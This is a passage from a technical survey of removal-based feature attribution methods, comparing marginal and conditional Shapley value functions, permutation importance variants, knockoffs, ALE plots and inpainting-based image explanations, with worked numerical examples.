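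Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, such as ecstasy and mushrooms. Because there were so few features, they could take replacement values directly from matching rows. They then trained a separate forest for every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

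A researcher who wants to know which features are informative can therefore use one model instead of a thousand. But agreement with a thousand other forests is not a reason to favor an explanation of how this particular forest works.

Frye and colleagues also used their artificial two-cluster data to test explanations against a known answer. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the five features that make a row an outlier had the five largest attributions. The detector classified every row correctly, but a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

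They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. That seems to overstate the detector's fault, since many of the spliced rows really are outliers and flagging them is correct. The problem is instead that comparing one outlier with another reveals little about what was odd in the first.

### A treatment that predicts death

Another example in the paper shows a conflict between the two functions that has nothing to do with extrapolation. The data have one feature for the severity of a disease and one for the intensity of treatment, and the outcome is death. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of them get intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the mildly ill. The model has learned the true death rates:

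| | Ordinary treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20% | 10% |
| Severely ill | 90% | 80% |

Intensive treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups. But 73% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 27% of those who don't, because most of the patients who receive it are severely ill.

For a severely ill patient with intensive treatment, the marginal attribution of the treatment is −0.05 and the conditional one is +0.11. Both are correct, because the model assigns a lower risk to treated patients than to untreated ones of the same severity, and knowing that a patient is getting intensive treatment suggests a higher risk. But a doctor who took +0.11 as a reason to withhold treatment would be making a dangerous mistake.

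The marginal function does worse over the whole dataset. Frye and colleagues define a feature's global Shapley value as its average attribution for the probability of the correct class. These values sum to the model's accuracy minus an offset for class frequencies, where accuracy means how often the model would be right if it picked answers at random according to its own probabilities. With the death rates above, the treatment's global value is −0.023 under the marginal function and +0.054 under the conditional function. Each value is naturally read as a share of the accuracy, so the negative value makes the feature look harmful to accuracy, although the best model without it is slightly less accurate. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative marginal value in the abalone data.

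They present such negative values as a clear shortcoming of the marginal function. These negative values do mean that the global values can't be read as shares of accuracy. For the individual patient, though, the marginal attribution has the right sign for the question a doctor is likely to ask.

### How far attributions can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much attributions can change when the model or the input changes. For a change of model from $f$ to $f'$, suppose the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all the inputs that the value function uses. Every $v(S)$ then changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. For all $d$ features together this gives

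$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x) \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the models, taken over realistic inputs for the conditional function and over all inputs for the marginal function. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ on realistic inputs, so the bound for the conditional function is zero and the attributions must be identical. At $(1, 0)$ the models differ by 1, so the bound for the marginal function is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. The marginal attributions, $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$, are about 0.7 apart.

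The bound alone does not explain the census result. Because $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference on any realistic input, the 1.5% of cases in which the networks disagreed could make $\varepsilon$ large. The similarity of the conditional attributions was an empirical finding.

For changes in the input, the guarantee is better for the marginal function. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

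$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for the marginal function. For the conditional function, $L + 2BM$ takes the place of $L$, where $B$ is the largest size of the output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the removed features changes with the kept values. The extra term arises because changing a kept value also changes which replacements fit it.

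In data with two clusters, this extra effect can be large. Suppose the clusters are again at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the model is $f = x_2$. If a method keeps only $x_1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.45 to 0.55 changes which cluster is more likely, and the expected value of $x_2$ jumps from 0.10 to 0.90. The marginal value stays at 0.5. So conditional attributions don't depend on differences between models that no real input could reveal, but a small measurement error in one feature can change them a lot.

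### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing between the marginal and conditional functions according to the explanation's purpose. They recommend the marginal function, which is "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and the conditional function, which is "true to the data", when the model is only a tool for studying a natural mechanism. They tested one case of each kind.

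For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their means in the dataset. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

This result was almost inevitable because Chen and colleagues measured risk in log odds, which are a linear function of the features in a logistic regression. The marginal Shapley value of a feature therefore equals the drop in log odds when that feature moves to its mean, as they point out.

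The test also probably doesn't represent what a rejected applicant can do. She can pay off a debt or change jobs, and either may alter several inputs to the bank's program at once. The causal defence of the marginal function concerns interventions on the inputs themselves, which she can't make. To advise her, one would need to know how her circumstances affect each other, and neither value function contains this information.

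For the second case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

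A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the gene that matters, the marginal function gives that gene no credit, while the conditional function spreads the credit over the group. For example, in the linear model $f = 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1)$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the conditional function gives the features 2 and 3 if they are independent. If their correlation is $\rho$, they get $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so the difference between them shrinks to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1.

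Changing the model can also spread credit. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, the credit was already spread in the model's weights, so marginal Shapley values were enough. A biologist could therefore change the model instead of the value function and avoid estimating conditional distributions.

### What it means for a feature to be irrelevant

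"True to the model" and "true to the data" are broad labels. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, try to make the choice more exact by starting from irrelevance. A null importance is a precise statement of what has to hold for a feature to count as irrelevant, like the null hypothesis of a statistical test. They define several, including these:

- **Functional:** the model's output never changes with the feature, so $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ of the other features.
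- **Marginal statistical:** the feature, taken alone, is independent of the outcome. (This use of "marginal" has nothing to do with the marginal value function.)
- **Conditional statistical:** the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known.
- **Risk-based:** the best model of a given type predicts just as well without the feature.
- **Causal:** changing the feature in the world would not change the distribution of the outcome.

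Whether a feature matters depends on the definition of relevance. In the example with two equal features, suppose the outcome always equals them. The model $f = x_1$ does not use $x_2$, so $x_2$ is functionally irrelevant. It is also conditionally irrelevant, because it adds no information once $x_1$ is known. But it is not marginally irrelevant, because it predicts the outcome perfectly by itself.

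Shapley values match these definitions only loosely. The marginal function always gives zero to a functionally irrelevant feature, but a zero doesn't prove irrelevance, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. The conditional function gives 1/4 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, although each is redundant given the other, so an analyst can't use it to decide which columns to drop. Raskutti and colleagues make the same point about Shapley values based on prediction error. In a chain where $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $X_3$, which affects the outcome, $X_1$ is useless once $X_3$ is known, but it still gets credit because a Shapley value also averages over subsets without $X_3$.

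Fairness criteria differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. This is a marginal statistical null applied to the predictions. The second census network's zero attribution for sex concerns functional irrelevance instead. A network can ignore the entry for sex and still violate demographic parity, because the other columns can carry information about sex.

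Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless the methods are known to target the same kind of irrelevance. By that standard, neither the experiments with linear functions nor the loan test can show that the marginal function is better in general, because both compare the methods against a quantity that one of them calculates exactly.

### Objections to both functions

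*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice of value function a "catch-22". The marginal function makes the model extrapolate, while the conditional function requires modeling how the features are related and makes every attribution depend on which features are included.

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if an applicant has both a high income, $A$, and a clean credit record, $B$. Half the applicants have each, independently of the other. For an applicant with both, $A$ and $B$ each get an attribution of 0.375, and these add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.25. Now suppose the table also has a column, $C$, that always equals $B$. The conditional attribution of income rises to 0.417, and $B$ and $C$ get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model's decisions have not changed, but income now seems more important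 than the credit record.

With the marginal function, nothing changes as long as the model ignores $C$, but the conditional function requires the analyst to decide whether $B$ and $C$ count as one player or two. In a real example, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features received less, although the model did not use it. They suggest this could be useful for revealing that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had left out.

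*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* also describes difficulties that arise even if all the features are independent and the two functions are equal. One concerns the additivity axiom, which requires the Shapley values for the sum of two games to equal the sums of the values for each game. Without it, other rules for dividing the credit would satisfy the remaining conditions. The axiom suits models that add up separate effects but is hard to justify for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, so three features with values $(10, 1, 0.1)$ each get a third. Equal shares make some sense because replacing any one feature with its average makes the product zero, but they don't show how the output would respond to smaller changes.

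People may also mistake an attribution for advice. Suppose a person's score is $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2 while the average score is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of 2. Since $x$ is above average and has a positive attribution, this person might try to raise it further, but the score is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

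The paper concludes that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and that explanations should be designed for specific uses. Chen and colleagues also want the use to come first, but they don't consider having two value functions a fatal flaw. The two groups disagree about whether a Shapley value is a good answer once the question is clear. It isn't for the engineer with the broken sensor, but an average over many subsets may be quite reasonable for the geneticist looking for promising candidates among correlated genes.

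### Which explanations analysts find clear

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* examines whether the choice of value function affects the people who use the explanations. Its 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on matters such as credit, health and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, in most conditions, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, computed with one of eight value functions. They then decided whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

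The clearest explanations came from a variant of the marginal function that draws each removed feature independently, so the replacement values may not fit together. These explanations' odds of being rated "clear" were 1.52 times the average for all the explanations. If the average chance of that rating were 50%, theirs would be about 60%. The paper suggests that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to understand.

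The other results don't support this interpretation very well. The ordinary marginal function and the conditional function were about equally clear, with odds ratios of 1.18 and 1.23. A baseline of zeros (0.57) and uniform random draws (0.79) also ignore the relations between features, yet participants found them more confusing than average. Given the standard errors, even the difference between 1.52 and 1.23 could be due to chance.

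The conditional function may also have been at a disadvantage. The study used neural networks to approximate the Shapley values so that explanations could be produced quickly enough. The approximation agreed with a slower, more accurate calculation on the most important feature 63% of the time for the conditional function and 82% for the clearest variant. Participants' judgments may therefore have reflected the quality of the approximation as well as the choice of value function.

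None of the eight functions improved the accuracy of the participants' decisions. The conditional function did raise their confidence (odds 1.58 times as high as without an explanation), as did a baseline of means (1.49 times). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that this could encourage automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. A realistic replacement value therefore does not protect against overconfidence, and the fact that a reader finds an explanation clear is poor evidence that it will improve decisions.

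## Choosing more realistic replacement values

Frye and colleagues could take conditional replacement values from matching rows in the drug survey because ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 combinations. In most tables, no other row has exactly the same income, age and debt, so realistic replacement values have to come from a second model that describes the data. The model being explained does not change.

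### Conditional distributions for tables

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, changed only one step of KernelSHAP. They draw replacement values for the removed features from an estimated conditional distribution instead of from random training rows.

Their simplest estimator treats the features as jointly normal. Given the kept values, the removed features then also follow a normal distribution, with

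$$\text{mean} = \mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data, and the subscripts mark the entries for the kept features $S$ and the removed features $\bar S$. The matrix $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients of a linear regression of the removed features on the kept ones. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a kept value of 1.5, the distribution has a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The program draws many values from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Inserting the mean once is enough only for a linear model. If $f = x_2^2$, the output at the mean is 1.82, but the average output is 2.01.

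Incomes and waiting times are far from normally distributed, so Aas and colleagues also offer a version based on a Gaussian copula, which describes how features depend on each other separately from the distribution of each one. The program converts every value to its percentile and then to the standard normal value at that percentile, applies the formulas above, and converts the results back. For example, an income at the 93rd percentile becomes 1.5. A draw of 1.35 for the removed feature becomes the 91st percentile of that feature's observed values, and because every draw is converted this way, none can fall outside the observed range.

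Both versions fail when a correlation can't describe the dependence. Suppose $x_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2$ is always its square. Their correlation is zero, so the Gaussian estimator ignores $x_1$ and draws $x_2$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2. About a quarter of the draws are negative, even though a square can't be negative. The copula version avoids negative values but can still combine $x_1 = 2$ with $x_2 = 0.1$.

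For such data, Aas and colleagues weight the training rows by how closely they resemble the input $x^*$ on the kept features. Row $x^i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x^*, x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D_S$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the kept values, divided by the square root of their number, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The estimate of $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs, with the removed values taken from each row in turn. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the method keeps one feature, which has a variance of 1 and a value of 1.5. A row with a value of 1.4 gets a weight of 0.61, a row with 1.2 gets 0.01, and a row with 0 gets practically nothing. With a very large $\sigma$ all rows count equally, and the method turns back into KernelSHAP.

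The number of close rows falls quickly as the method keeps more features. If a table has 2,000 rows of independent normal features, the weights in this example add up to about 65. If the method keeps three features, all with a value of 1.5, the weights add up to about 0.4, so hardly any row is close. Aas and colleagues found that this estimator works very well when it keeps only a few features, but that the Gaussian and copula versions do better with more. They therefore use nearby rows for up to three kept features and the Gaussian or copula version for larger subsets. Choosing $\sigma$ properly would require a separate search for every subset and every input, so they try two shortcuts, either using one $\sigma$ for all subsets of the same size or setting it to 0.1 throughout.

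In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP did worse than all the new estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian estimator was generally the best, as expected with Gaussian data. The test compared each method's results with the exact conditional Shapley values, so it measured how accurately the methods compute the conditional function. The original KernelSHAP's differences from those values are not errors for someone who wants the marginal function.

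### Regression instead of replacement

An analyst can also estimate the conditional value function without replacement values. The average that defines $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the prediction of the model's output from the kept values alone that minimizes expected squared error. The analyst can therefore run the model being explained only on real rows, record its outputs, and train a second model to predict those outputs from the features in $S$.

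Frye and colleagues train one network $g$ for all subsets, with the removed features masked, to minimise

$$E\Big[\big(f_y(x) - g_y(x_S)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f_y$ is the model's probability for class $y$. The average runs over rows, classes and subsets, with each subset as likely as its weight in the Shapley formula.

Their other estimator generates data with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. An encoder compresses a row into a few hidden variables, and a decoder turns these back into a row. A second encoder learns to predict a distribution over the hidden variables from the kept features alone. To produce a replacement, the program samples hidden variables from this distribution and decodes them.

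The squared error above also serves to compare the two estimators. It can't reach zero, because the kept features don't fully determine the output.

| Data | Marginal function | Generative estimator | Supervised estimator | Matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

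The lowest achievable error is known only for the drug survey, where it is 0.0436. The marginal function's error is 0.0198 above this, the generative estimator's 0.0100 and the supervised estimator's 0.0005. The generative estimator therefore removed only about half of the marginal function's avoidable error.

The supervised estimator also varied less between training runs and needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations of the explained model. But it has to be retrained for each model, while one generative model can be used to explain any number of models trained on the same data. A generative model also produces rows that people can inspect, so a doctor may notice unrealistic ones, such as a male patient recorded as pregnant. The supervised estimator returns only a number.

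### Tabular foundation models

A separate regression for each subset is usually more accurate than a single network for all of them. But ten features already require 1,022 regressions, which is too many to train a large neural network for each. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a whole training table and some new rows, and predicts the outcomes for the new rows in one pass. To estimate $v(S)$, the method gives TabPFN the columns in $S$, with the explained model's outputs as the outcome, so no subset requires further training.

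The following errors for the marginal function, a separate random forest for each subset, and TabPFN version 2.5 are averages over all subsets with equal weight. The TabPFN variant was also trained on real tables and averages eight passes.

| Dataset (features) | Explained model | Marginal | Random forests | TabPFN | TabPFN's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (7) | smooth | 8.68 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2 minutes |
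| Abalone (8) | smooth | 9.14 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 4 minutes |
| Diabetes (10) | linear | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 14 minutes |
| Wine (11) | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 | 29 minutes |
| Census (14) | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 3 days |

On the abalone data, which has eight features, TabPFN's error was about 3% lower than that of the best earlier method, an autoencoder that took about 12 hours. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors, so their running times aren't strictly comparable.

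TabPFN did best when the explained model was smooth and worse when it was built from trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another. Olsen and Christensen describe the difference as slight. That fits the census data, but on the wine data TabPFN's error is much closer to the marginal function's than to the forests'. For the diabetes data, ordinary linear regressions reached an error of 0.126 in two seconds. Olsen and Christensen repeat the advice of an earlier comparison to choose a second model that resembles the explained one, and this resemblance seems to matter more than how powerful the second model is.

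The number of subsets still doubles with each added feature. Explaining 162 predictions for the census data took three days, though Olsen and Christensen give 35 days for the tree-based alternative. With one pass instead of eight, TabPFN took about 11 hours and had nearly the same error.

They also tried to avoid the separate calculations by giving TabPFN the complete table once and marking the removed columns as missing. On the abalone data with seven features, version 2.5 then had errors between 5 and 6.5, not far below the marginal function's 8.68. They suspect few tables in TabPFN's training data had entire columns missing. If so, TabPFN was itself making predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

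### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Permutation importance has a simpler fix because it replaces one feature at a time. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* describes a version called conditional model reliance. A regression predicts the feature from all the others, and the program shuffles only the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. Each row's new value is its own predicted value plus another row's residual. This sum can fall outside the possible range, as in the example with proportions above 1.

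Borgonovo and colleagues therefore shuffle residuals on a different scale:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores, by way of percentiles, as in the copula method.
2. Fit a flexible regression that predicts the score of feature $j$ from the scores of the others.
3. Subtract the predictions to get the residuals, and shuffle these across rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.
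5. Convert the result back to the original scale.

For example, two features might be uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between their normal scores. A row has the value 0.93 for both, so both scores are 1.5. The regression predicts a score of 1.35 for the second feature. Adding a residual of −0.5 gives a score of 0.85, which is the 80th percentile, so the new value is 0.80. A residual of 0.8 gives a score of 2.15 and a value of 0.98. The value can't exceed 1, however large the residual is.

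Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features. The scores are then jointly normal, so the residuals are independent of the other features, and another row's residual is as suitable as the row's own. Without this assumption, the method can fail completely. Suppose again that $x_2$ is the square of $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ is harmless because a flexible regression predicts it exactly and leaves no residual. But a given square is as likely to come from a negative $x_1$ as from a positive one, so the regression for $x_1$ predicts zero. The residual is then the whole score, and the method shuffles $x_1$ as freely as ordinary permutation does.

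Borgonovo and colleagues tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, whose features do follow a Gaussian copula. At a correlation of 0.9, the importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ came close to the correct value of 0.033 for the linear regression and the neural network, but varied more for the random forest.

Even the correct value is easy to misread. $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a coefficient of 1 but now rank below $x_7$, which has a coefficient of 0.5 and an importance of 0.042. They rank lower because the restricted measure counts only what a feature adds to all the others, and $x_1$ adds little to $x_2$. An analyst who dropped both features for their low scores would lose the most important information in the table. Shuffling them together, keeping each row's two values paired, raises the squared error of the true formula by 0.63, compared with 0.375 for $x_{10}$, the strongest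 single feature.

For the Boston regression with products of features, the importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65, and the tax rate and highway access became the most important features, as they were for the neural network. Nobody knows the correct importances or whether a Gaussian copula fits these data. Borgonovo and colleagues offer a useful check that requires knowing neither, which is to plot the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling. Freely shuffling the column for large lots produced a long tail of absurd predicted prices, and restricted shuffling removed most of it. The check can reveal gross extrapolation, but it would miss wrong predictions that fall within the ordinary range of prices.

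### Knockoffs

Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a column, built so that swapping it with the original leaves the joint distribution of all columns unchanged. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* uses knockoffs as replacement values. Borgonovo and colleagues object that the copies follow the right distribution only under conditions that most realistic data don't meet. They instead construct knockoffs from normal scores and convert them back to the original scale, which gives a similar guarantee if the data follow a Gaussian copula.

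In the ten-feature simulation, it did about as well as shuffling residuals. In the Boston regression, however, the importance of large lots was still 54, compared with 220 for free shuffling and 0.72 for shuffling residuals.

A realistic copy doesn't have to differ much from the original. An exact duplicate of a column meets the definition of a knockoff, and replacing a feature with its duplicate gives an importance of zero. Programs are therefore designed to make the copies as different from the originals as the definition allows, but strong dependence between features limits that difference. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, if each copy has the same correlation with its original, that correlation must be at least 0.8.

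### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in 2020 to reduce the extrapolation in plots of a feature's effect. An ALE plot is also a curve, like a partial dependence plot, but it comes from small steps. The program divides the range of feature $j$ into intervals with end points $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. It moves each row in an interval to the upper and the lower end, changing nothing else, and averages the differences in output. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve:

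$$\widehat{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_{ij} \in \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big],$$

where $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$. No counterfactual input lies further from a real row than the width of an interval.

But even a short step can leave the data manifold. In the earlier model $f = x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$, the training data do not determine $c$. If $c = 100$, moving $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 while $x_2$ stays at 0.5 raises the output by 10.1, although real outcomes rise by only 0.1 when both features rise by 0.1. The ALE curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 101. When the features are less strongly dependent, short steps mostly stay close to the data and the problem is much smaller.

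Borgonovo and colleagues turn the steps into two importance scores. The first is half the average squared difference across an interval, and its size depends on the number of intervals. For a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, it is 0.005 with ten equal intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred. In the simulation, this score's values and rankings were both far from correct. The second score divides each difference by the width of the interval before squaring, so it measures slopes. It ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with the other features that have a coefficient of 1, as if all were independent.

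Unlike restricted shuffling, the slope score therefore measures how the model responds to a feature, and it doesn't fall when another feature in the table can substitute for that feature. This would suit an analyst who wants a marginal explanation with fewer unrealistic inputs. Computing the slope score takes no more work than computing the ALE plot, though both it and the restricted shuffling score are sensitive to the choice of intervals.

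### Inpainting photographs

For photographs, the second model is an inpainter, a generative network that fills a hole in a picture from its surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the output for class $c$ without region $r$ as an average over plausible fillings:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = E_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_r, x_{\setminus r})\big],$$

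where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the picture. This is the conditional value function again, with the inpainter in place of the unknown distribution.

Because trying every region is impossible, FIDO gives each pixel its own probability of being kept. It samples masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels with an inpainter, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. The aim is to find a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence high when the inpainter fills in everything else. The final probabilities are the attributions. Processing one picture took about a minute on one graphics processor.

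Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite, looking for a small region whose removal destroys the classifier's confidence, but this highlighted more irrelevant specks. They suspect that lowering one class's score is too easy, because any of the other 999 ImageNet classes can rise in its place. In a test on 1,533 photographs, they removed pixels in order of attribution and filled the gaps with their strongest inpainter. FIDO with that inpainter lowered the classifier's score with the fewest pixels removed. They acknowledge that using the same inpainter in the test may have favoured this version, but versions with weaker generative fillings also beat blurring, grey and random colours.

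Agarwal and Nguyen found a weakness in FIDO's aim. If only a bird remains, the inpainter must generate the whole background from the bird, a task it was not trained for, and the resulting backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore removed the object and had the inpainter extend the background over it.

In one experiment, researchers cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in different ways to test how recognisable the birds remained. A classifier still identified the correct species in 26.4% of the pictures after blurring, 13.3% with grey filling and 8.9% with inpainting. The figure was only 4.4% with random noise, so a low figure does not show that the picture looks natural.

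They then used the inpainter in occlusion with a sliding patch, in LIME, and in their version of a method that searches for the smallest region to blur. The localisation error in the table is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels overlaps too little with the labelled object. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are set to zero, starting with the most important. Lower values are better for both measures.

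| Method | Localisation error, usual filling | With inpainting | Deletion score, usual filling | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Smallest region | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The gains are consistent but small. A box around the entire photograph has a localisation error of about 39%, so the sliding patch is hardly better than no explanation. Good localisation also doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate, since a classifier may rely on the background.

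Two other measurements bear more directly on the problem of unrealistic inputs. When a large sliding patch lay entirely outside the box around the object, filling it with grey changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainting. About a fifth of LIME's partly grey pictures were assigned to three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom), while the inpainted pictures were spread almost evenly across classes. Inpainting also made LIME's attributions more consistent across random seeds, except on photographs that were mostly of birds and medium-sized objects.

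One filling takes about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, so filling all 4,356 positions of the sliding patch takes almost 15 minutes for one photograph, and filling LIME's 1,000 samples takes over three minutes.

### Limiting how far marginal queries stray

Another approach starts from the marginal function and excludes or discounts its worst inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define

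$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of realistic inputs. A program can compute this by taking replacement values from other rows and discarding every counterfactual input outside $\mathcal{Z}$.

Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and the input is $(1.5, 1.5)$, with the same two normal features and a correlation of 0.9. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the ellipse that contains 99% of the data. If the method keeps only $x_2$, the replacement for $x_1$ must be between 0.20 and 2.50 for the point to stay inside the ellipse. About 59% of the $x_1$ values from other rows fall outside this range, and the rest average 0.90.

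| Value function | $v$ with only $x_2$ kept | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Restricted to the ellipse | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 1.35 | 0.825 | 0.675 |

The restricted function gives the unused feature some credit, though less than the conditional function does. It doesn't require the conditional distribution, but its attributions depend on the chosen boundary. As the ellipse grows, the attributions approach the marginal ones. If the two features are always equal, a region that contains only real rows makes the restricted and conditional functions identical. Discarding combinations also takes more computation when there are many dependent features, because few combinations fall inside the boundary.

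Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, avoid a sharp boundary. Their joint baseline value function multiplies the output by the density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a baseline. A prediction of minus a million dollars at an impossible input counts for nothing, because its density is zero. Nobody can change the attributions much by altering the model only where data are extremely rare.

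However, the attributions now explain the product of output and density, so they add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of the difference between two predictions. For example, a model that always returns 1 ignores both of its features. But with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1.5, 1.5)$, each feature gets an attribution of −0.13, because the density falls from 0.365 at the baseline to 0.112 at the input. The method also needs a density estimate at every input it evaluates, including the rare inputs where estimates are worst.

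### Errors in the second model

Errors in the second model cause errors in the attributions. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of values of $v$ with fixed weights, so if the estimate of $v(S)$ is off by $e(S)$, the attributions are off by the Shapley values of $e$.

The output is the prediction when all the features are kept, and the average prediction, which is easy to estimate, when none are. The error is practically zero in both cases, so the errors in the individual attributions cancel when added up. In the last row of the table above, estimating the correlation as 0.8 instead of 0.9 would change the attributions from 0.825 and 0.675 to 0.9 and 0.6. Both pairs add up to 1.5, so a correct total does not show that the individual attributions are correct.

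The squared error from the regression approach can show which of two estimators is better even when the true conditional distribution is unknown. But the lowest possible error is usually unknown too, so we can't tell from it whether the better estimator is good enough. Averaging the error over subsets can also hide large errors for the few subsets that determine a particular attribution.

### When the replacement restores the feature

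Even if the second model is perfect, a feature's measured importance can shrink as its correlation with another feature grows. Suppose $f = x_1$ is the correct model and both features have a variance of 1. Replacing $x_1$ with a draw from its distribution given $x_2$ raises the mean squared error by $2(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The increase is 2 when the features are independent, 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. The model relies entirely on $x_1$ in every case, but the error rises less at higher correlations because the replacement tends to be closer to the original value.

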